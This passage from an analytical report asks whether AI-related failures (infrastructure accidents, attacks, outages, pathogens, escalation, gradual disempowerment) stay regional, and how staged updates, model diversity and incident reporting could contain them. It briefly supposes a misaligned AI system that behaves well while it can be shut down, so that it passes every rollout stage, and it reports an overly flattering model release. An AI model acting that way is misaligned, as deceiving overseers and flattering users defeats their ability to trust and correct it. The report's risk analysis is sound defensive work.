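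Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between the defences, and these could matter a lot. A cyberattack that cuts communications makes it harder both to contain the attack and to recover from it. Estimates of g and e based on disasters in which communications kept working would therefore be too low for such an attack.

The second scheme, from *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018), classifies catastrophes by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure worldwide, and the reasons people fail to prevent it. The mechanism matters because the failure of a critical system in one region, such as a bad harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe by itself.

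Avin and colleagues sort these mechanisms into natural processes of global scale, such as winds that carry dust; networks that people have built, such as airlines and the internet; and *replicators*, which copy themselves. A replicator can be biological, digital or cultural, like a virus, a computer worm or an ideology. The mechanisms often combine, as when a virus spreads through air travel. They use "spread" more broadly than this report does, to include the dust cloud from an asteroid, which this report counts as a common cause because it harms every region directly.

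More recent work on AI doesn't connect these schemes to the question of regions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. One of them, "reach", concerns whether the harm extends beyond the people involved in an activity, not how many countries it affects.

Combining the two older schemes with the distinction between causes and triggers gives four questions to ask about any failure:

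1. Do the regions share its cause, such as a model, a supplier or a flaw?
2. Do they share its trigger, or does each region meet the trigger separately?
3. Does the failure spread from one region to another?
4. Does it seek out survivors?

If every answer is no, the failure stays in one region, except by coincidence. A yes to the last question is the most worrying for recovery, because then neither distance nor luck protects a region for long.

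### Accidents, attacks and lost services

Suppose grid operators in five regions use the same AI model to balance supply and demand, and the model mishandles a rare combination of extreme heat and low wind. All five regions have this flaw, but their weather differs, so they don't share the trigger. A blackout can spread along power lines but not across an ocean. Because the failure isn't deliberate, engineers can start repairs once it is over, and other regions can switch off their copies of the model. Waymo's stalled taxis were a small example of this kind of failure. If the trigger were a date or an update, all five grids could fail on the same day.

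Links between power grids can help or hinder recovery. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on which places could withstand and recover from global catastrophes. It notes that the many cross-border links in the European grid let countries help one another, but cites the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a sign that links can also be a weakness.

An AI-assisted attack on power or finance is harder to classify, because the attacker chooses which regions to hit. AI might help an attacker find flaws in many systems and strike them all at once, which would make the trigger worldwide. But most attackers have reasons not to do this. Criminals who demand ransoms need victims who can pay, and a government at war mainly wants to disable its enemy. Either kind of attack would leave other regions working unless it spread beyond its targets, as NotPetya did.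 A group that wanted worldwide collapse would look for regions that were still working and attack them next.

The best evidence that a region can recover from such an attack comes from Ukraine. Jehn and colleagues report that operators there returned the power grid to manual control after Russian attacks disrupted its digital parts. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Ukraine's neighbours were still functioning and could help. Jehn and colleagues also expect fewer modern grids to have a manual mode.

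Finance would probably be harder to restore region by region. Power grids on opposite sides of an ocean aren't physically connected, but the banks there owe one another money and use the same international payment networks. A bank that wasn't attacked could still fail if its borrowers abroad couldn't repay their loans.

A bad update, a fault in a shared filter or a government order could simultaneously stop all the AI services on which essential work depends. The cause and the trigger would both be worldwide, and the failure wouldn't need to spread or continue to do damage. Every region would fail, but each would keep its power stations, hospitals and staff. If staff can do the work without AI, the result would be a difficult few weeks; otherwise, people could die for lack of services even though all the equipment is intact.

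Past outages are good evidence about failures that last hours but provide little evidence about failures that last months, because in the longest case, the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, customers could switch to other models.

### Pathogens, war and the slow loss of influence

A pathogen made with AI help starts in one place. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic as malicious in origin, cascading in its growth, and a vector risk in its final stage. The regions don't share a cause of failure at the outset, but people carry the disease between them. The pathogen can't target survivors, although its makers might release it again in places it had missed. If many groups could get the same help from the same AI model, there might also be several separate releases.

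Chin groups pathogens with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes the effects of all of them as mostly confined to those directly involved. That description fits a chemical attack much better than a contagious disease, because a virus with a two-week incubation period can reach a region 5,000 kilometres away and nerve gas cannot.

Military escalation could begin with AI advice if two rival governments relied on models with the same flaw. In a crisis, each model might overestimate the chance that the other side was about to strike and recommend striking first. Only the rivals share the flaw and the crisis that triggers it, but the war could spread through alliances. If it became nuclear, soot from burning cities could darken the sky over countries that had no part in it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a nuclear war that starts from a false alarm and ends in "nuclear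 winter" as an accident that grows through leverage and destroys the habitat.

Neutral countries would not be targets in a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues point out that no country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, and that the larger oceans there would moderate the cooling in a nuclear winter. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* gives some historical support for the second point. It combined historical records with climate reconstructions for 31 large islands, and found that nearly all of them probably felt the effects of the eruption, but less than continental sites at the same latitude did. The smallest temperature changes were on islands in the Southern Hemisphere. One eruption is only a rough guide to a nuclear winter, and it provides no evidence about whether AI advice could start a war.

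The review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear how plausible pandemics and nuclear war are as causes of extinction. Some people would probably survive either, but that doesn't mean they could restore a power grid.

Human influence could also decline without any disaster, a process Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and support. As AI systems take over that work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

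This decline has the same cause in every region, because any company or army gains an advantage by handing work to a cheaper or faster system. It needs no trigger, and it could also spread through competition, since a region that kept people in charge might lose trade and military power to regions that didn't. This makes it what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a capability risk. People have time to notice the decline because it is slow, but a region that waits too long may have no one left with the authority to reverse it. The argument is plausible, but no society has yet gone through the process.

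| Failure | Shared cause? | Shared trigger? | Spreads? | Seeks out survivors? | Could some region recover? | Evidence and its strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident in AI-run infrastructure | Often | Usually not | Along physical links | No | Very likely | Moderate: real accidents, none catastrophic |
| AI-assisted attack on power or finance | If targets use the same software | If the attacker chooses | Possibly | Possibly | Likely, unless the attacker wants global collapse | Moderate for one country's power grid, weak for finance or the world |
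| Simultaneous loss of AI services | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No | Likely, if people can work without AI | Good for hours, poor for months |
| Pathogen made with AI help | Not at first | No | Yes | Only if attackers continue | Likely on some remote islands | Moderate: Covid-19, which was far from a worst case |
| Military escalation from AI advice | Among the rivals | Among the rivals | Through alliances and soot | Not in neutral countries | Likely in parts of the Southern Hemisphere | Moderate for climate effects, very weak for the role of AI |
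| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | None needed | Through competition | Not deliberately | Unclear, possibly none | Weak: argument only |

### Failures that change class

These verdicts can change during a failure. Covid-19 began as a local outbreak, and PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, cites an estimate of 27.3 million excess deaths worldwide by June 2024 (uncertainty range 19.3 to 36.3 million). An observer on the first day would have been right to call it a regional failure, but other regions would still have had no reason to relax. If cases double every three days, a region that responds 15 days late faces 32 times as many cases.

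The response to a local accident can also turn it into a global failure. Suppose an AI model causes deadly accidents in one country's chemical plants, and the provider doesn't know which other plants are at risk. It may withdraw the model everywhere that evening. Hospitals and grid operators on other continents then lose a service that was working for them, with the withdrawal as the common cause. The provider may still be right to withdraw the model, but the decision is much easier if customers can manage without it for a few weeks.

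Regions that fail together can recover if some of them restore services early enough to help the others. For example, if AI services fail in all five regions on Monday and two regions restore their hospitals by Thursday, those two can send staff and equipment to the other three.

### People who can work without the system

Skilled people are the most basic requirement for recovering from a loss of AI services. Italy provided an early test when it suddenly banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Three studies used data from GitHub, where programmers store and publish code, to compare changes in Italian developers' work with changes in the work of developers elsewhere over the same period. This comparison helps separate the effects of the ban from those of worldwide holidays or trends.

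Three studies of the ban reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban. Their releases soon returned to the earlier level, and their total activity showed no systematic change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on the overall output of more experienced developers, and only small losses on routine tasks such as debugging. *Beyond Code* (2025) used a matched sample and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and recovered once it ended.

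None of these effects comes close to a collapse, but the test was mild. ChatGPT was only about four months old, so the developers had learned their trade without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* also reports tentative evidence that people in Italy used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to get around the ban. These networks would not have helped if the service itself had failed. A ban on all AI tools in 2030, when some developers may never have worked without one, could have a much larger effect.

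Colonoscopy offers a more direct test of whether people lose skills while AI helps them. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without this software at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced it for routine use and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

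The study has no control group, so seasonal differences, a trend over time or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when AI is not used.

A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

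| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software. After it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both results. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A ratio of about 0.8 lies within both intervals, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. The software also gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable benefit, so they may have relied on it very little. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers, which makes it less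 likely that the difference comes from rival research groups.

Even in the Polish figures, doctors working without AI found adenomas in a share of colonoscopies that was about 79% of the earlier share, so losing the software would have made the service worse but would not have ended it. This is reassuring only for work in which AI assists a person who still does the whole task. If AI reads scans by itself for ten years, there may be nobody left who can read them.

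Recovery also requires enough skilled people. Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 1,000 scans a day and its ten remaining radiologists can each read 40. If the system fails, they can cover only 400 scans, however well they have kept up their skills, so the hospital needs a plan for choosing which 600 to postpone.

### Parts, computing, time and an end to the attack

Skilled staff also need working equipment. A region that runs AI models on its own computers can continue without a foreign provider, but it needs an earlier version or an unrelated model in case the fault is in the weights. The computers will eventually need replacement chips, and Jehn and colleagues point to the world's dependence on semiconductors from Taiwan. If trade stops, local control can therefore keep a service running for some time, but not indefinitely.

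Some repairs depend on each other. Restarting a power grid requires communication between its operators, and most communication networks need electricity. Jehn and colleagues therefore recommend backup systems such as shortwave radio, and power stations that can start without outside electricity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that planners shouldn't use computers to store their instructions for a power cut.

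A region has to recover before its essential supplies run out. Suppose it has 60 days of imported medicine and needs 90 days to restore its ports. It will run out a month early unless it cuts use by a third from the first day. If it starts rationing on day 30, it has to cut use by half. Rationing early can thus replace a larger stockpile, but only if officials quickly recognise that the failure will last.

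Repair also has to be faster than any continuing damage. If an attack has disabled 120 substations and engineers can restore ten a day, they need 12 days. If the attackers disable another four a day, the engineers gain only six a day and need 20 days. At ten a day, the repairs never finish. After an accident, no attacker keeps adding damage, which is the main reason to expect faster recovery from accidents than from attacks of the same initial size.

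### Islands as refuges

Most research on where people could recover is about islands. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. A later ranking of 20 islands on 14 factors had the same top three, followed by Japan and Cuba, according to Newswise. The agreement is not strong confirmation, since both rankings come from New Zealand researchers who were looking for similar qualities.

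Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands were generally less prepared for epidemics. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more than normal. These comparisons are observational, and the islands that could close their borders effectively also tended to be more democratic. But longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands and not elsewhere, which suggests that being an island helped.

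Boyd and Wilson left open how quickly each island could close its borders. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 carries a new disease. If an island admits 100 people a day for 30 days, the chance that none of the 3,000 brings in the disease is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it admits ten a day, the chance is about 74%. If it admits 100 a day but quarantine stops 95% of infections, the chance is about 86%. Good quarantine can therefore protect an island better than a 90% cut in arrivals, while allowing more engineers and doctors to enter.

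An island that does well in a pandemic may do badly in other catastrophes. Jehn and colleagues found no place that is resilient against everything. Isolation keeps out disease but also makes it harder for help to arrive if the power grid fails. Digital systems help officials track an epidemic but give attackers more targets. Australia had the widest range of strengths, but as an American ally it could be a target in a nuclear war.

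Jehn and colleagues counted a factor even if it had only a single mention in one document, and they sometimes inferred a country's resilience from its general characteristics. They warn that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, and that few studies examine which regions could recover from a large cyberattack. Their review also didn't cover a worldwide loss of AI services. An island has no obvious advantage in that case, since it may use the same models as everyone else.

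### Whether lost trade could bring down an untouched region

A region that escapes the original failure may still collapse because it can no longer import what it needs. This is a serious objection to counting surviving regions by where the damage occurred. Jehn and colleagues conclude that even Australia and New Zealand could struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser.

Shortages can also have disproportionate effects, because one missing part can stop a whole factory. In the Second World War, destroying roughly 30% of Japan's industrial capacity cut its production by about 80%, according to Jehn and colleagues. Islands are especially exposed to shortages. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, stress that an island refuge has to withstand the indirect effects of a nuclear winter as well as the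 cold.

Some estimates of what survivors could do on their own rest on optimistic assumptions. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* models harvests after a worldwide loss of infrastructure and assumes that people could make and distribute enough hand tools and equipment for draught animals. It notes that harvests would be smaller if they couldn't. A region that imports its tools might not be able to make and distribute enough of them in time for the first planting season.

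But a region that loses trade can still keep some essential functions. New Zealand makes its own nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus already in its soil could last for years or even decades. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow more food than they need, although they lack the industry to maintain a modern economy without imports. Farmers who use little fertiliser or machinery should keep their harvests near normal. These places could probably feed people and keep order, which is a large part of recovery, while running out of some medicines and electronic parts.

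The objection is weakest for short failures. If AI services stop everywhere for a week, most regions can live on their stocks until shipping and production resume. It is strongest when several large exporters lose their power grids for a year.

The number of surviving regions also matters, because they can trade with one another. Suppose each region makes 70% of essential goods, independently of which goods the others make. One surviving region then has 70% of what it needs, two have 91% between them, and three have 97.3%. The gain would be smaller in practice because industries cluster, and no number of surviving regions could replace a good made only in a destroyed region.

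Survivors also have to be willing to trade. Jehn and colleagues warn that export bans could do particular harm, because each country that hoards gives its partners a reason to do the same. They note that after Tambora erupted in 1815, only imports from Russia averted famine in Europe. They therefore recommend that governments agree before a catastrophe on how to maintain trade, while no country knows whether it will have grain to sell.

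## Can staged updates and a diversity of models keep failures regional?

A region can trade with others or send them help only if it is still working when they fail. Staged updates can keep some regions working, because a fault may become apparent while they still run the old version. Using different models in different regions can do the same, because a defect in one model may be absent from the others. Both measures have drawbacks, and neither works against every kind of fault.

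### How a staged update works

The provider tests the update on its own machines, then sends it to a small group of users known as a *canary*. For a set period, engineers watch that group for crashes, errors and complaints. If they see nothing wrong, they send the update to a larger group and wait again. If they find a fault, they stop the rollout and restore the old version.

After the crashes of July 2024, CrowdStrike extended this procedure to its detection rules and let customers choose when and where to receive them. The procedure would probably have contained the July fault, because the fault crashed computers quickly. If the company had updated five regions an hour apart and still withdrawn the file after 78 minutes, only two regions would have received it.

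Before the failure of June 2025, Google had released the faulty code in stages, but it did not stage the policy that triggered the failure. In its incident report, which Ventrata reproduced, Google promises that important new code will be off by default, behind a switch that engineers turn on gradually. Google believes such a switch would have exposed the fault early, but that seems to depend on a faulty policy arriving while the switch was on in only a few places. Google also promises to copy worldwide data in stages, which looks like the surer protection because the policy's blank fields would have crashed the first cloud region that received them. But eight months after the June failure, a settings change still caused errors in seven cloud regions, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026).

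OpenAI has had two faults that it failed to contain during rollout, one by minutes and the other by days. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes a new monitoring program that overloaded the software controlling its larger groups of machines. The company had tested the program on one group without problems, because the overload occurred only in groups above a certain size. Machines also stored copies of one another's addresses, which hid the damage for up to 20 minutes. The rollout took 29 minutes, and the first alert came after 22. Engineers found the cause three minutes later, but the overload had locked them out of the software they needed to remove the program. Full recovery took more than four hours.

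OpenAI promised slower rollouts for such changes, emergency access for engineers, and drills in which it deliberately releases a bad change to check that its systems catch it. The drills are valuable because a bad change that goes undetected will still reach everyone in a staged rollout, just more slowly.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o over about a day, and took two more days to conclude that the model was faulty. A small trial had not exposed the fault because the users in it liked the model. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and decided that bad behaviour can block a release, but it did not promise a slower rollout. If it had released the model to one region a day from Thursday 24 April, the fifth region would have been due on Monday, after OpenAI had recognised the problem.

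### Faults that outlast the stages

Staging keeps a failure regional only if the provider detects the fault and stops the release before the last stage. Suppose five regions receive an update a day apart, so the last one receives it four days after the first. Suppose also that detection takes *m* days on average and is equally likely on any day, however long the fault has already gone unnoticed. The detection time then has an *exponential distribution*, and

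P(fault reaches all five regions) = e^(−4/m).

If detection takes one day on average, this is about 2%. If it takes 30 days, it is about 88%. Releasing the update a week apart instead stretches the four days to 28:

| Average time to detect the fault | Stages a day apart | Stages a week apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 3 days | 26% | under 0.01% |
| 10 days | 67% | 6% |
| 30 days | 88% | 39% |

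Longer stages also delay good updates. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the last region stays exposed for four weeks. For urgent fixes, providers can shorten the stages rather than skip them. Even stages an hour apart would contain most faults that crash machines within minutes, though they would do little against bad advice.

A small canary group can miss a rare fault. If an update causes harm in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful case. A trial of 30,000 lowers that chance to about 5%, but someone must still recognise the harm.

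Some faults would go undetected even if each stage were very long. An update released in March 2026 with a flaw in its handling of leap days could run in every region for nearly two years, then fail in all of them on 29 February 2028. A misaligned system that behaved well as long as people could shut it down would also pass every stage.

The choice of users for each stage also matters. A canary release to 1% of users in every region exposes the update to many languages and local conditions, so it is more likely to meet a local trigger, and no region loses much if the update fails. But if the failure can spread, a few bad copies in every region are more dangerous than many in one. A cautious provider could first run the update on a few isolated machines in each region, then release it one region at a time.

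### Frequent local failures or rare global ones

Using different models across regions can help even when nobody notices a fault in time. Suppose each of five regions uses its own model, with an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year. As in the earlier example, at least one region fails in 41% of years, but all five fail in only one year in 100,000. If the regions instead share one model with the same 10% chance of failing, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, then all five fail together in 10% of years and none fail in the rest.

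Five separate models are much better than one shared model if a working region can help a failed one, as would be true of AI systems that run hospitals or power grids on different continents. But if the models guard laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and a failure in any region would start a pandemic, the shared model is better. It fails in 10% of years, while at least one of the five separate models fails in 41% of years.

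Most failures fall between these cases. Let *s* be the chance that a failure in one region becomes a global catastrophe. With separate models, the yearly chance of a global catastrophe is about 1 − (1 − 0.1s)⁵, which equals the shared model's 10% when *s* is about 0.21. Separate models are therefore safer if fewer than about one in five regional failures would become global.

That threshold assumes all the models are equally reliable. If the regions pooled their testing budgets and cut the shared model's failure rate to 2%, separate models would be safer only if *s* were below about 4%. Separate models also share some wrong answers, so the chance that all five fail is probably well above one in 100,000. A government could reasonably want several models for its hospitals but a single, heavily tested one for its pathogen laboratories.

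### The dispute over software monoculture

Security experts argued about the same trade-off twenty years ago, when Microsoft Windows ran on nearly every personal computer. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that works on all of them. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost any computer they reached had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to require more variety. Their publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

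Bruce Schneier, one of the seven co-authors, later listed weaknesses in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He pointed out that a single system secured by experts can be safer than two systems run by less expert staff. Crops get their diversity from hundreds of varieties, but an organisation can usually afford only two or three kinds of software, and he thought two were little better than one. That last view seems too pessimistic for accidental failures, since two independent models that each fail in 10% of years both fail in only 1% of years. The objection is stronger when there is an attacker, who may need to find only one more flaw.

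Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, asked which attacks a monoculture makes worse. The US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers, and they held a workshop on the risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the findings:

| Attack exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
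|---|---|
| Mistakes in how staff set up a machine | Safer, because experts can perfect one standard setup |
| Flaws in the software itself | More dangerous, because one flaw exposes every machine |
| One machine's trust in another | Possibly safer, because variety gives attackers more ways in |

The workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was. It recommended that the Air Force go ahead, but add *automated diversity*, in which a program randomly rearranges each copy's layout in memory without changing what the copy does. An attack that relies on a particular layout then usually crashes the copy instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

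That defence has two gaps for regions. If an attack crashes the software instead of taking it over, every region still loses the service at once. Rearranging an AI model in memory also doesn't change its answers, so a model that confuses two dose units would do so in every copy.

### Decisions about individuals

A more recent dispute concerns *algorithmic monoculture*, in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of one type, such as whom to hire. Critics fear that anyone the algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain jobless however many algorithms the firms use. If all the firms rank candidates identically, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because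 the results follow from its ranking.

This is a good reply about hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work when firms used different algorithms. Regional failures are like the threshold case, because the number of power grids that fail in a year isn't fixed, so one region's failure doesn't spare another.

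They find more merit in the objection that several algorithms together contain more information than one. Their answer is to combine many algorithms into an *ensemble* that every firm uses, though they doubt whether this is practical. An ensemble would have mixed effects on regional risk. Suppose all five regions face the same conditions and rely on a majority vote of the five independent models from the earlier example. The vote fails in about 0.9% of years, compared with 10% for a single shared model. When each region uses its own model, at least one region fails in 41% of years, so the vote makes regional failure much rarer. But every failure of the vote is worldwide, so all five regions fail together nearly 900 times as often as with one independent model each.

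### Different models from the same data

Regions may want different models but have only one large body of data to train them on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) find that whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together depends on where the errors come from.

If an error comes from random choices during training, retraining with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for learning methods that are stable in a particular sense, the chance of every model failing on a given case shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows.

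Training more models on the same data doesn't fix errors caused by a gap in that data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition. A dataset of 1,000 patients has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including nobody with it. All the models trained on that dataset might then misdiagnose the condition, whether there are two or fifty. With 5,000 patients, the chance of this gap falls to about 0.7%.

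These are theorems about simple yes-or-no classifiers, not tests of large language models, but the point about gaps should apply to those models too. If five regions train their own models on much the same public text, the models can miss the same things. Data from each region's own hospitals or power grids would probably add more useful variety than another model trained on that text.

### What a national AI programme makes independent

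A national AI programme is a government's effort to secure AI services that its own institutions control. Programmes with the same name could give very different protection, because a country can host a foreign company's service, run a foreign model itself or train its own:

| Layer | Foreign service in local data centres | Downloaded foreign model | Model trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and stored data | Local | Local | Local |
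| Login and control systems | Often foreign | Can be local | Can be local |
| Timing of updates | Usually the foreign provider's choice | Local choice | Local choice |
| Weights | Shared | Shared | Local |
| Training text and safety methods | Shared | Mostly shared | Often similar |
| Chips | Imported by most countries | Imported by most countries | Imported by most countries |

A country that downloads a foreign model can also keep using it after a foreign government orders its withdrawal. But the country still depends on the same weights as the model's other users, and only a different model can remove that dependence.

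Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMPUTE*, distinguish keeping data inside a country from having local control over the operator, the encryption keys and access. They work for a company that promotes its own network of computers, and their paper reports no measurements. But Amazon's Virginia outage, which stopped services on other continents, shows why the distinction matters.

Rules about where data may go can also obstruct recovery. Kakkad and colleagues argue that if no approved computer is available, the system should hold the request, refuse it or use a backup that the rules already permit. A strict rule could therefore stop a working region from taking over a failed region's hospital services. Governments could avoid this by approving and testing foreign backups for essential services in advance.

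A country that switches to its own model may protect others more than itself. Suppose five regions share a model that fails everywhere in 10% of years, and one of them changes to an independent model that fails in 20%. That region now fails twice as often, but the chance that all five fail together drops from 10% to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The other four gain a neighbor that might be able to help when their model fails, while the fifth becomes less reliable, so governments that consider only their own reliability will probably choose too little diversity. The four could offer the fifth something in return, such as help with testing the independent model.

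### Reporting incidents across borders

Sharing reports between countries can shorten the time a fault goes undetected. The earlier calculation assumed the same chance of detection however many regions had the update. Suppose instead that each region with the update has an equal chance of finding the fault on any given day and warns the provider as soon as it does. If one region receives the update each day, the first four have used it for 4, 3, 2 and 1 days before the fifth receives it, a total of ten. With an average detection time of 30 days per region, the chance that the fault reaches all five falls from e^(−4/30), or 88%, to e^(−10/30), or 72%. With weekly stages, the total is 70 days and the chance falls from 39% to 10%. Reporting therefore helps much more when the stages are long enough for warnings to arrive.

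Pooling cases also helps investigators detect defects that every region already has. Suppose a shared model causes one suspicious death every ten days in each of five regions, and investigators need three cases to see a pattern. Collecting three cases would take an average of 30 days in a region working alone, but six days if all five regions shared their cases.

Current laws may miss many of these warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. If a pharmacist in one country notices a model's wrong dose before the patient takes it, a harm-based rule may not require a report, even though hospitals elsewhere need to know about the error.

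Thresholds can also hide a shared fault. One of SB 53's thresholds is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If five countries each adopted that number and counted only their own cases, a fault that seriously injured 20 people in each country would injure 100 in total without crossing any country's threshold. EU rules for financial companies avoid part of this problem by requiring firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause.

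Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, including shared causes, spread across borders, and near misses that reveal a fault elsewhere. Some events, such as a model giving dangerous help with biological weapons, would require action before anyone was hurt, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. For continuing harms with no clear start, they suggest watching for an unusual change in the rate, which might have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o sooner than waiting for one serious case.

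The team that designed the criteria tried them on ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two called for an alert, and three called for no response, including an alleged ricin plot that the team classes as a near miss. This shows how the criteria work, but it is weak evidence that they would catch most dangerous faults, since the same team designed the criteria and ran the test.

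Reports also have to reach someone who can stop the rollout, over a channel that still works during the failure. Google's status page went down with the service it was meant to report on. An international warning system could fail in the same way if it ran on the affected cloud or AI model.
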